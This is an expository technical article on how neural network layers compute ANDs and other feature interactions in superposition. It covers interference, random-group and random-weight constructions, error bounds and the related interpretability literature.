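# Computing ANDs and other feature interactions in superposition

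## Features, superposition and the problem of computing an AND

A layer of a neural network computes in superposition when it calculates more nonlinear functions of the input than it has nonlinear units. This introduces some error, which stays small only while few of the properties that the network represents are present at once. Computation in superposition is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that a person can understand. Researchers in this field found early on that many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. If a network spreads each calculation over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many calculations, inspecting neurons one at a time reveals little about what the network does.

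Most of the theory concerns the logical AND of two properties, which is about the simplest way two properties can interact. For example, a network may represent that a text is in French and that it is a contract, and a later step may need the combined property "contract in French". A thousand properties form about half a million such pairs. The question is how many neurons a layer needs to make all of these combinations, or a useful selection of them, available.

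### Features as directions

On any one input, the d units of a layer output d numbers, which form a vector in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this vector. Features here are nearly always Boolean: the value is 1 when the property is present (the feature is then "active") and 0 when it is absent. The standard model gives each of the m features a direction, a vector φ of length 1, and takes the activation vector to be the sum of the directions of the active features:

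a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₘφₘ

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defended this picture of features as directions partly on practical grounds in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step if its input weights point the same way. Older evidence includes word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention exceptions in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, such as quantities that vary along curves in trained language models and concepts that take up several dimensions. The picture is an assumption in the constructions and proofs.

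To get a feature back out, one takes a weighted sum of the d numbers, r·a, where the read-off vector r contains the weights. The obvious choice of r for feature k is that feature's direction, φₖ. If all the directions were perpendicular, this would return the feature's value exactly, but d dimensions allow only d perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more than d features, so some directions must overlap.

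In high dimensions the overlaps can be small. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random directions lies along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1,000, and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

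Careful placement of the directions improves on random placement only to a limited extent. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, implies that among m directions in d dimensions some pair overlaps by at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the bound is 0.030, almost the same as the typical overlap of a random pair. Careful placement can reduce the largest overlap, which will be a little under 0.2 among the fifty million pairs of 10,000 random directions.

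Superposition concerns the directions that represent features, so a neuron that responds to several things is not enough to establish it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not overlap and no information is lost. The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* takes its title from this distinction.

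### Interference, and why few features may be active

Applying the read-off φₖ to the activation vector gives

φₖ·a = fₖ + (the sum of φₖ·φⱼ over all other active features j).

The sum in brackets is the interference. With s features active, it has about s terms, each of size 1/√d and random sign. The terms partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so their sum grows as √s and the interference on one read-off is about √(s/d). In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution of the read-off for directions with random Gaussian coordinates. It has mean 1 and variance (s + 1)/d for an active feature, and mean 0 and variance s/d for an inactive one.

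Interference grows with the number of active features. Let d be 1,000 and m be 10,000. With 10 features active, the typical interference is 0.1, and a cut-off at one half easily separates present from absent features. With 250 active, it is 0.5, and about one in six absent features would exceed the cut-off, giving about 1,600 false positives on a single input. With all features active, the interference would be around 3, or three times the signal.

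The typical error in a single read-off is √(s/d). For all 10,000 read-offs to be right at once, even the largest of their random errors must be small. That error is roughly four times the typical one, so with only 10 active features it is already close to 0.4. Keeping it small requires the number of dimensions to grow like s log m.

Guaranteeing a small error for every possible set of s active features is harder still, because in some sets the overlaps with φₖ all have the same sign and add up without cancelling. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that about s² log m dimensions are enough. With that many, every overlap can be made smaller than ε/s, so s of them add up to less than the permitted error ε. The paper also proves that any linear scheme needs nearly as many dimensions, at least of order (s²/log s)·log(m/s), even if the read-off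 vectors differ from the feature directions. A nonlinear decoder could work with about s log(m/s).

The typical case and the worst case are easy to confuse. The LessWrong post *some costs of superposition* explains the random-walk argument well, but at first it used the worst-case overlap, √(8 ln m/d), as the typical one. A reader pointed out that the typical overlap is 1/√d. Another noticed that the post's formula would allow fewer than three of 100 features to be active in 100 dimensions, although perpendicular directions would allow all 100.

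Papers differ on whether features in real networks are sparse enough. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, call sparsity both a prerequisite for superposition and an empirical reality in large models. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, rely on sparsity just as much, but regard it as an open question whether even a significant fraction of features in practice are sparse. Language at least supplies many candidates. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a feature for a little-known person, which would be active on far fewer than one in a million words.

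### What one ReLU adds

Even when two features x₁ and x₂ are available without any interference, a linear read-off cannot compute their AND. Let g be any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant. Then g(0,0) + g(1,1) equals g(0,1) + g(1,0), because both sides contain each weight once and the constant twice. For the AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The errors of g on the four inputs must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The largest error of the estimate (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 is exactly 1/4.

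A ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit, outputs max(0, x), so it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU with two input weights of 1 and a constant (the "bias") of −1 computes the AND exactly.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | best linear estimate | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
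| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

An error of 1/4 still lets a cut-off at one half sort the four cases correctly, but it causes problems when a later step adds several ANDs together. The linear estimates for "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄" add up to (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1/2, and so do the estimates for "x₁ and x₃" and "x₂ and x₄". The sum of the estimates is therefore the same however the features are paired, whereas the sum of the true ANDs depends on the pairing.

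### Half a million neurons, and what to count

The direct way to compute every pairwise AND of m features is to use one ReLU per pair. That takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for m = 1,000. This is wasteful because if at most 10 features are active on any input, at most 45 pairs have both members active, and at least 499,455 neurons output zero. Any saving from superposition has to come from the fact that so few pairs are active at once.

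The size of the saving depends on what is counted, and researchers use similar names for different counts. They may count the dimensions of the stored vector (the list of numbers that carries the features from one step to the next), the nonlinear units, or the parameters, which are the weights and biases adjusted in training. In a plain network with d neurons in every layer, these counts are linked because the stored vector has d entries and each weight matrix has d², but this relationship need not hold in theoretical work.

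Li and colleagues determine how many dimensions a stored vector needs for a family of threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. For inputs with few active features, this number is a small multiple of s log m. They state that each AND still has its own readout unit, so 1,000 features require 499,500 nonlinear units. Hänni and colleagues count ReLU neurons, and read each AND with a linear sum over those neurons. For 1,000 features, the weights of all those sums would fill a table with 499,500 rows. Leaving these weights out of the count is a choice, and a reasonable one if the next layer uses only the sums it needs. Adler and Shavit count both neurons and parameters, and argue that the number of parameters better indicates how many features a network computes.

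Adler and Shavit's main point depends on the difference between storing features and computing with them. Storing m′ features so that each can be read back when few are active takes only on the order of log m′ dimensions. They prove that a network whose parameters can be set to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs needs at least about √m′ neurons and m′ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million outputs, log₂ m′ is about 20 and √m′ is 1,000. Both figures omit constant factors, so the comparison shows only how the two requirements grow.

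Computing ANDs takes far more resources than storing features, even though the stored input features already determine every AND. The next layer cannot get an AND from a weighted sum of those features, so the ReLU layer has to produce activations whose weighted sum gives the AND.

### When a feature counts as readable

Hänni and colleagues distinguish two standards for this. A feature is linearly separable in the activations if some read-off vector r gives a larger value on every input where the feature is present than on every input where it is absent. The gap between the two groups may be as narrow as one likes. A feature has an ε-linear representation if some r, with a constant term allowed, satisfies

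|r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε

on every allowed input x. The read-off must come close to 0 or 1 each time.

The AND problem exists only under the stricter standard. Under the weaker one, the AND can already be read from the inputs, because x₁ + x₂ is 2 when both features are present and at most 1 otherwise. Under the stricter one, a nonlinear layer is needed, because no linear readout of the inputs gets its error below 1/4, as shown above. Hänni and colleagues adopt the stricter standard because features that are merely separable may fail to combine in later layers.

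Elhage and colleagues used a third criterion in their experiments, applying a ReLU to each read-off and requiring the average squared error to be small. A two-feature example from Shi and colleagues shows how much more lenient this is. It stores f₁ and f₂ in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then returns f₁ and ReLU(−h) returns f₂, without error unless both features are active. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that this decoder recovers approaches 100 per cent, while the best linear read-off recovers half, however rare they are. A researcher testing this representation with linear probes (weighted sums fitted to data) would therefore conclude that much of the information was missing.

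Averaging the error matters as much as the ReLU does. With 1,000 features, 10 of them active, 45 of the 499,500 ANDs are true. A network that outputs 0 for every pair computes nothing, yet its average squared error is only about 0.00009. It fails the ε-linear standard because its error on each true AND is 1. This matters for trained networks because training usually minimises an average.

### Where the question came from

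The first trained example is in the 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, which is mostly about storage. For computation they chose the absolute value, because two ReLUs produce it exactly: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each input feature was zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each. With 3 features and 6 neurons, the network learned this solution, using one neuron for the positive values of each feature and another for the negative values.

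They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of only 20 features by the textbook method. Each feature's error was weighted 0.8 times as much as the previous one's. Each neuron computed with a single feature when features were often active. When features were sparse enough, neurons were each used for several features, and the network still approximated the absolute values.

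Elhage and colleagues traced how features share neurons in one of their trained networks. One neuron takes in one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and passes its output to the two results with weights of reciprocal size, 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron outputs 2. The first result is then 1, as it should be, but the second receives an unwanted 4. If the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the neuron outputs 1/2. The second result is then correct, and the first receives an unwanted 1/4. The interference is therefore almost entirely in the second result. Another neuron corrects this by strongly lowering the second result whenever the first feature would disturb it, which makes the sum negative, so the ReLU at the output sets it to 0.

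This showed that training can find shared computation, but it did not establish how much computation can be shared. Elhage and colleagues noted that they could not use the loss to measure the gain, because making the features sparser changes the task. Each output also depends on only one input feature, so the task does not require features to interact.

A month later came a model that allows exact analysis. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, replaced the ReLU by squaring and asked a few neurons to stand in for many. The target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with one term per feature. A neuron shared by two features produces

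(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂,

and the last term is an error. If both features are rarely nonzero together, the product x₁x₂ is usually 0 and the error seldom appears. Scherlis and colleagues make this precise with the kurtosis of the inputs, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values. Sharing pays only when the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, and then only for features of middling importance. The most important ones get a dimension to themselves and the least important get nothing.

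For Boolean features, the product x₁x₂ is the AND of the two, so this model does include an interaction between features, but as a term to keep small. Because every term feeds into a single output number, no individual result can be read on its own. Hänni and colleagues accordingly judged that earlier models either involved almost no computation or left part of it outside superposition. They also objected that these models depend on features of declining importance and that none starts with inputs already in superposition.

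The problem in its present form dates from January 2024, when Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni published a long set of working notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Adler and Shavit credit the three with introducing it. With Lawrence Chan, they then turned part of the notes into the paper by Hänni and colleagues. The task is called Universal AND, or U-AND, in the literature and all-pairs AND here. A single layer of d ReLU neurons takes as input m Boolean features, at most s of them active. For every pair of features, there must be a read-off vector that recovers their AND from the d outputs to within ε on every allowed input. The aim is to make d as small as possible.

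Every pair of features counts equally, so the layer cannot do well by computing the AND accurately for only a few pairs. The direct method connects each neuron to a chosen pair, which takes about half a million neurons for a thousand features. The three authors reduced this number by connecting each neuron to a random group of features instead.

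## Computing every pairwise AND with random groups of features

Suppose that each of the m features has an input line of its own, which carries the feature's value. (Inputs that are already in superposition need a wider layer.) Hänni and colleagues choose at random which features each neuron takes input from. Every feature joins a neuron's group with probability p, independently of the others. Features in the group get a weight of 1, the rest get 0, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If N active features belong to its group, the neuron outputs

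max(0, N − 1).

The output is therefore 0 for one active feature, 1 for two and 2 for three.

An output of 1 means that two features in the group are active, but not which two, so the AND of a specific pair has to be read from several neurons. The neurons that take input from a feature form that feature's codeword. The read-off for the AND of two features is the average output of the neurons shared by their codewords. When both features are active, every shared neuron outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a shared neuron has a nonzero output only if other active features happen to be in its group, which is rare as long as few features are active.

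With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each neuron's group contains about 50 features, which form about 1,250 pairs. Each codeword contains about 500 neurons, and any two codewords share about dp² = 25 neurons. On an input with three active features, about 73 of the 10,000 neurons have a nonzero output, roughly 25 for each of the three true pairs. The layer has one neuron for every 50 ANDs.

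The designer draws the weights at random once, then keeps them fixed and uses their known values to build the read-offs. Randomness is used to prove that good networks exist, since they must exist if nearly every draw gives one. Random Gaussian weights can also work in place of 0s and 1s.

The features must be Boolean. If a single active feature had the value 2, every neuron in its codeword would output 1, and all 999 ANDs that involve it would appear to be true. Hänni and colleagues list this restriction first among the limitations of their framework.

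### The error in three cases

Consider one pair of features, on an input with s active features in total.

If both members of the pair are active, there are s − 2 other active features. Each belongs to a given shared neuron's group with probability p, and if it does, it raises that neuron's output by 1. The mean read-off is therefore 1 + (s − 2)p instead of 1.

If one member is active, it cancels the bias, and the neuron outputs the number of other active features in its group. The group has s − 1 other features, so the mean output is (s − 1)p, but it should be 0.

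If neither feature is active, a shared neuron outputs 0 unless at least two other features in its group are active. Its output is N − 1 when N is at least 1, and 0 when N is 0, so its mean output is sp − 1 + (1 − p)^s. For small sp, this is close to s(s − 1)p²/2, which is the number of active pairs times the chance that both members of a pair are in the group.

With p = 0.05, the mean read-offs are as follows.

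| Active members of the pair | Mean read-off | s = 3 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | sp − 1 + (1 − p)^s | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| one | (s − 1)p | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| both | 1 + (s − 2)p | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.90 |

The largest error, about sp, arises when one member of the pair is active. It grows in proportion to s because all the weights and outputs are positive or zero, so other active features can only raise a read-off. The interference between stored features grows only as √s, because random signs partly cancel.

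The read-offs also scatter around these means. Each other active feature contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to a neuron's output, and averaging over dp² neurons divides the variance by that number. With one member active, the standard deviation is therefore about √(s/(dp)), or 0.06 in the example with three active features and 0.19 with twenty. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, derives the same dependence and points out that lowering p reduces the mean error but increases the scatter, because it leaves fewer neurons to average over. The networks Newgas trained on this task ended up with dense weights, so every neuron contributed to every result.

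How small can p be? The number of shared neurons, dp², must not fall to zero, so p can shrink only about as fast as 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair log⁴m shared neurons on average. The mean error is then about

s·log²m/√d

when one or both members are active, and about s²·log⁴m/(2d) when neither is. At a fixed s, the main error halves when the layer becomes four times as wide.

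The paper's bounds have an extra factor of s in each case because they are calculated as if every disturbed neuron were off by the largest possible amount, about s. An exact count avoids the extra factor. When one or both members of the pair are active, the error is a sum over the other active features. Each adds the fraction of the pair's shared neurons that also belong to its codeword, which is close to p.

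The error stays below ε if d exceeds a constant times s²·log⁴m/ε². For fixed s, this is Õ(1/ε²), the width in Hänni and colleagues' theorem. The number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, even though the number of ANDs grows as m².

This width can fall below Adler and Shavit's minimum of roughly √m′ neurons. They acknowledge this and explain that neither the inputs nor the outputs are compressed here. Their minimum also depends on the parameters having to encode which ANDs were chosen, which is unnecessary in a layer that always makes every pair available.

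### Three active features, then twenty

When three features are active in the example, three pairs have both members active, 2,991 have one, and the remaining 496,506 have none. A cut-off at one half classifies every pair correctly on about 95 per cent of these random inputs.

With ten active features, the same cut-off no longer works. Pairs with one active member have a mean read-off of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so about a third of them exceed the cut-off of one half. There are 9,900 such pairs, so over 3,000 are false positives, compared with 45 true ANDs.

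A higher cut-off helps when few features are active. The read-off of a true pair is never below 1, because every shared neuron outputs at least 1. A cut-off just under 1 therefore misses no true pairs, and with ten active features it lets few false ones through. With twenty, however, pairs with one active member have a mean read-off of 0.95, and about four in ten of them reach 1, which gives more than 8,000 false positives against 190 true ANDs. Raising the cut-off further would remove most of these, but it would also reject the true pairs on inputs with three active features, whose read-offs are close to 1.05. How strongly a read-off of 1 indicates a true AND thus depends on how many features are active, and a fixed cut-off does not account for this.

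If every input had exactly 20 active features, the cut-off could be midway between 0.95 and 1.90. The means for one and for two active members differ by 1 − p whatever s is, so the errors would come from scatter around those means. Even if every pair had its full 25 shared neurons, about one in a hundred of the 19,600 pairs with one active member would land above the cut-off, producing about as many false positives as there are true ANDs.

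The ε-linear standard is harder to meet than a cut-off. With 20 active features, even the best rescaling and constant term leave the three means 0.19 away from their targets of 0, 0 and 1. The best linear estimate from the inputs, which needs no neurons, has an error of 0.25, so using ten thousand neurons in this way reduces the error by only 0.06.

### The unluckiest pairs

The theorem guarantees a small error for every pair on every allowed input, and the example falls short of this even with three active features. Pairs share 25 neurons on average, and most share between 15 and 35, but among half a million pairs some will share far fewer. The number of shared neurons follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and the tail of that distribution implies that the smallest overlap is about five or six neurons.

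Suppose a pair shares only five neurons. Each of the other 998 features has a chance of about 0.0012 of being connected to at least three of the five, so at least one probably is. About twenty are connected to at least two. If the active features are one member of the pair, a feature connected to three of the neurons, and another connected to two, the five outputs add up to 5 and their average is 1, exactly as for a true AND.

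The logarithms in the width come from the need to cover such pairs. The chance that a given pair shares no neuron is about e^(−dp²). There are about m²/2 pairs, so dp² has to exceed roughly 2 log m for every pair to share at least one neuron. With a thousand features, this means that pairs must share about 14 neurons on average.

An unsigned online note, *Computation in Superposition*, applies this condition to figures from work on a small language model: about 4,000 features, 500 neurons, and 10 to 20 features active at once. Every pair shares a neuron only if p is above 0.18, but interference stays small only if p is well below 1/s, which is between 0.05 and 0.1, so no value of p satisfies both conditions. At p = 0.03, only 36 per cent of the pairs share a neuron, so the layer could not compute most of the ANDs.

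Hänni and colleagues use more than one neuron per pair because an average over very few neurons is unreliable. Their choice of log⁴m shared neurons leaves a wide margin. The working notes from January 2024, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how likely a sum of independent random variables is to be far from its mean. The chance that an overlap differs from its mean of log⁴m by more than log³m is at most 2e^(−log²m/3). As m grows, this falls faster than any power of m, so the sum over all pairs is still close to zero.

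A related problem in combinatorics suggests that the task doesn't strictly need such a margin. *Linear time Constructions of some d-Restriction Problems* (2014) defines a family of sets as (w, r)-cover-free if, for any w sets and any r others, some point lies in all of the w sets and none of the r others. If the sets are the codewords, with w = 2 and r = s, then on every allowed input each pair of features has a shared neuron that no other active feature disturbs. *Lower bounds for graph reconstruction with maximal independent set queries* (2024) quotes a known bound showing that the number of neurons this takes grows as s³·log m, with a single logarithm.

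With such codewords, the smallest output among the shared neurons would equal the AND exactly. But a linear read-off cannot take a minimum, and its fixed weights cannot single out the undisturbed neuron, which changes from one input to the next. Averaging the shared neurons works only if most of them are undisturbed.

A single logarithm is enough for the average too, if we set p = ε/(2s). A third feature's codeword is expected to contain a fraction p of a pair's shared neurons. If this fraction never exceeds 2p, for any pair and any third feature, then s other active features cause an error of at most 2sp = ε. The chance of exceeding 2p falls exponentially with dp³, the expected number of neurons that three features share. So dp³ only needs to be a constant multiple of log m, which makes d of the order of s³·log m/ε³. This has fewer logarithms than the earlier choice of p gives, but it grows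 as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

### How large the logarithms are

Hänni and colleagues round the total error up to log⁴m/√d in the last step of their proof sketch, which gives a width of log⁸m/ε². This bound leaves out constant factors. For a million features, log⁸m is 1.3 × 10⁹ with natural logarithms and 2.5 × 10¹⁰ with base-2 logarithms. If the permitted error is 0.1, dividing by ε² multiplies these figures by 100. The direct method takes 5 × 10¹¹ neurons, so changing only the base of the logarithm moves the bound from about a quarter of the direct method's width to five times that width. Shi and colleagues, who quote the base-2 figure, conclude that the theorem needs an explicit analysis at finite width before it can be used to estimate resources.

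The formula for p also works poorly in small layers. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, log²m/√d is 0.48 with natural logarithms. Each neuron would take input from almost half of all features, and with three active features, the mean read-off for a pair with one active member would be 0.95. To reduce p to 0.05 under this formula, the layer would need about 910,000 neurons, nearly twice as many as the direct method.

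Much of this excess comes from the proof rather than the construction. At fixed s, the paper's error terms add up to only about log²m/√d, so a width of log⁴m/ε² would be enough. For a million features, log⁴m is about 36,000 with natural logarithms.

The argument with p = ε/(2s) gives a neuron count with all constants included. If at most three features are active and the permitted error is 0.1, then p = 1/60. With a million features, about 26 million neurons are enough for a random draw to have about a 99 per cent chance of computing all 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs accurately on every allowed input. That is one neuron for every 19,000 ANDs.

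With a thousand features, the same calculation gives 14 million neurons, while the direct method needs half a million. A better choice of p reduces the construction's neuron count several-fold for both feature counts, but with a thousand features it stays above half a million. The width hardly depends on the number of features, so the construction saves neurons when there are very many features. With a thousand, it saves neurons only if some errors on unlucky combinations are acceptable, as in the example with 10,000 neurons.

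### ANDs of more than two features

The same design can compute the AND of n features. The bias becomes −(n − 1), so a neuron has a nonzero output only when at least n features of its group are active. The read-off averages the outputs of the neurons that take input from all n features. The expected number of such neurons is dpⁿ, so each additional feature multiplies it by p.

With p = 0.05, giving every triple of a thousand features 25 shared neurons on average takes 200,000 neurons, twenty times as many as for pairs. There are 166 million triples, so the layer computes about 830 ANDs per neuron, compared with 50 for pairs. For ANDs of eight features, the same overlap takes 6.4 × 10¹¹ neurons, which is far fewer than the 2.4 × 10¹⁹ the direct method needs but still more than any layer has.

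A larger p cannot remove the need for extra width either. When n − 1 of the n features are active, the other active features again cause a mean error of about sp, so p has to stay below ε/s. Each additional feature therefore multiplies the required width by at least s/ε. Hänni and colleagues state a width of Õ(n/ε²) for this extension, which does not fit the value p = log²m/d^(1/n) in their proof sketch. With that value, the error falls only as d^(−1/n), so making it ten times smaller requires a layer 1,000 times wider for n = 3 and 10,000 times wider for n = 4. The working notes do mention that denser connections make the interference vanish more slowly.

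A layer built for pairs can also compute some larger ANDs. *Computation in Superposition* gives a formula for three features, which adds the read-offs of the three pairs and subtracts the average output of the neurons that take input from all three features. If all three features are active, the read-offs sum to 3 and the average is 2, which leaves 1. If only two are active, the sum and the average are both 1, which leaves 0. The formula works only if every triple shares some neurons. In the example with 10,000 neurons, a triple shares 1.25 on average, and nearly 30 per cent of triples share none.

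ANDs of several sizes are useful because any Boolean function is a weighted sum of them. The exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is active, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND(x₁, x₂). For three features, the function that is 1 when an odd number are active equals

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

where each product is an AND. A layer that makes all ANDs of up to three features readable therefore makes every Boolean function of three features readable, with no further nonlinear units.

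The weights multiply the errors. If each AND is off by up to ε and the features are exact, the sum can be off by 10ε for three features, 36ε for four, and 116ε for five. Reading an odd-or-even function of five features to within 0.1 would require ANDs accurate to better than 0.001.

Hänni and colleagues use such sums to compute small circuits in a single layer. In a circuit with L successive steps of two-input gates, an output can depend on up to 2^L inputs, or eight inputs for three steps, so they place 2^L − 1 sets of neurons side by side, one for each size of AND from 2 to 2^L. They note that the width grows exponentially with the number of steps, and for deeper circuits they use successive layers that each compute only pairwise ANDs.

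## Reading ANDs out of a layer with random weights

Using random groups of features still requires choosing how many features each neuron takes input from and setting the bias to −1. Hänni and colleagues also prove a result that requires almost no design. They draw every input weight of a ReLU layer independently from a normal distribution, roughly as engineers do before training, then set all the biases to 0 and do no training. For a fixed number s of active features, the AND of every pair of features can be read from d such neurons with an error of Õ(1/√d). The width needed for an error of ε is therefore Õ(1/ε²), as with random groups.

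Every neuron in this layer takes input from every feature, so it is less obvious where the AND of one pair comes from. It is easier to see with neurons that square their input, and Hänni and colleagues derived their proof from that case.

### Squared neurons with random signs

For a single pair of features, two squaring neurons are enough, because

(bᵢ + bⱼ)² − (bᵢ − bⱼ)² = 4bᵢbⱼ,

and for Boolean features the product bᵢbⱼ is the AND. Now take d squaring neurons and toss a coin for every connection, so that each feature enters each neuron with a weight of +1 or −1. About half of the neurons give features i and j the same sign, and the other half give them opposite signs. The read-off adds up the outputs of the first half and subtracts those of the second. This would give the AND exactly if the other active features did not also enter each neuron.

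To see what the other features do, let w be the weights of one neuron and b the list of feature values, s of which are 1. The neuron outputs

(w·b)² = s + 2(the sum of wₖwₗbₖbₗ over all pairs k, l).

The read-off multiplies this by wᵢwⱼ/(2d) and sums over the neurons. The product wᵢwⱼwₖwₗ is always 1 when k, l is the pair i, j. For any other pair it is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is zero. So the mean of the read-off is exactly bᵢbⱼ.

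The scatter around this mean has two sources. The s in the formula adds ±s/2 to each neuron's term, with a variance of s²/4. Each active pair other than i, j adds ±1, and there are about s(s − 1)/2 such pairs. These contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over d neurons divides the total by d:

variance ≈ s²/(4d) + s(s − 1)/(2d).

With 10,000 neurons, the standard deviation is 0.04 for five active features and 0.43 for fifty. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of active features, s, because the number of active pairs grows as s².

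With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and ten active features, random groups gave over 3,000 false positives at a cut-off of one half. With squared neurons, the same cut-off is six standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so mistakes are very unlikely even among half a million pairs. If twenty features are active, about 800 false pairs exceed the cut-off, compared with 190 true ANDs. If fifty are active, about one in eight false pairs exceeds it.

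The improvement comes from the subtraction. With random groups, the mean read-off for a pair with one active member is about sp instead of 0. With random signs, the inactive member's weight doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the read-off adds and subtracts that output equally often, and the mean is 0.

Subtracting the average read-off weight from each weight removes the s²/(4d) term. The weights then sum to zero, so the unwanted s, which is the same in every neuron, cancels. For fifty active features, this lowers the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.35.

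Squared neurons also do well in the worst case. Suppose at most three features are active and every AND must be correct to within 0.1 on every such input. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, shows that with 1,000 features, about 41,000 neurons are enough for a random draw of the weights to have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. For a million features, the figure is about 78,000. The corresponding figures for random groups of ReLUs were 14 million and 26 million.

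The product of two features in the same squared sum, which was an error in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, is the desired result here because each pair of features has its own read-off.

### The same read-off with ReLUs

Hänni and colleagues use the same rule for the ReLU layer. A neuron's read-off weight is +η if the neuron's weights for the two features have the same sign, and −η if they have opposite signs, where η is a scaling constant. If at least one of the two features is inactive, the mean is 0 for the reason given above.

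If both are active, let u and v be the sizes of their two weights in some neuron, and let z be the total input from all other active features. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the average contribution is η/4 times

ReLU(z + u + v) − ReLU(z + u − v) − ReLU(z − u + v) + ReLU(z − u − v).

For u = v = 1, this expression equals 2 at z = 0, 1 at z = ±1, and 0 when |z| ≥ 2. In general, it is zero when |z| ≥ u + v, because all four inputs then lie on the same straight part of the ReLU, and positive otherwise. The signal therefore comes entirely from neurons where the other active features nearly cancel, so that the two features can push the input across the ReLU's bend.

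Such neurons become rarer as more features are active. The typical size of z grows as √s, so the fraction of neurons near the bend falls as 1/√s. If the weights have standard deviation 1, the average signal per neuron is about 0.25/√s before scaling, while the neuron's output is typically about √(s/2). Dividing the typical output by the average signal and averaging over d neurons gives a standard deviation of about 2.8s/√d.

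The formal version of the theorem states an error of √(s/d), which grows more slowly with s. But the proof has to divide by a signal of order 1/√s, and its last step does not divide the noise by it. This makes no difference when s is fixed, as in the theorem's main statement.

The following table gives the standard deviation of one read-off in a layer of 10,000 neurons, for a pair whose AND is false.

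| Active features | Squared neurons, ±1 weights | ReLUs, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 1.38 |

The ReLU figures are a little over three times as large in every row, so a ReLU layer needs about ten times as many neurons for the same error. The working notes *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* found squared neurons far more efficient than random groups of ReLUs, but left open whether this was a real advantage of squaring. Here, where every feature has its own input line, most of the advantage disappears once the ReLUs also have random signs.

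A second disadvantage of ReLUs is that the right value of η depends on s. If η is correct for five active features, a true AND gives a mean read-off of 1.38 when three features are active, 0.68 when ten are, and 0.47 when twenty are. With squared neurons, the mean is 1 in all these cases. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all input vectors have about the same length. If the lengths differ substantially, two additional layers can first bring the vectors to a common length.

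The signs are not essential to the method. Hänni and colleagues remark that the product of the two weights would also work as a read-off weight, as would any reasonably behaved function of the two that changes sign whenever either weight does.

Two small experiments agree with the theorem. The notes describe networks with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, trained to compute all ANDs or all XORs. Replacing the first layer with fresh random weights, freezing it, and training only the read-offs gave errors about as small as before. All but the largest errors were below 1/4, which a linear estimate of the AND achieves without any neurons. The notes call this weak evidence, since it was not yet clear how small an error should count as success. Newgas repeated the test in a forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, and found that a frozen random layer was worse than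 a trained one by only a constant factor.

Neuroscientists have studied a similar effect called nonlinear mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to combinations of the variables in a task. Shi and colleagues review a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, which showed that such mixing increases the number of dimensions that a population's activity occupies across task conditions. This lets a linear readout distinguish more combinations of conditions. In recordings from prefrontal neurons, the estimated number of dimensions reached its maximum once the researchers enlarged the population by resampling. It stayed below that maximum in a simulated population with the same noise, where each neuron responded to one variable.

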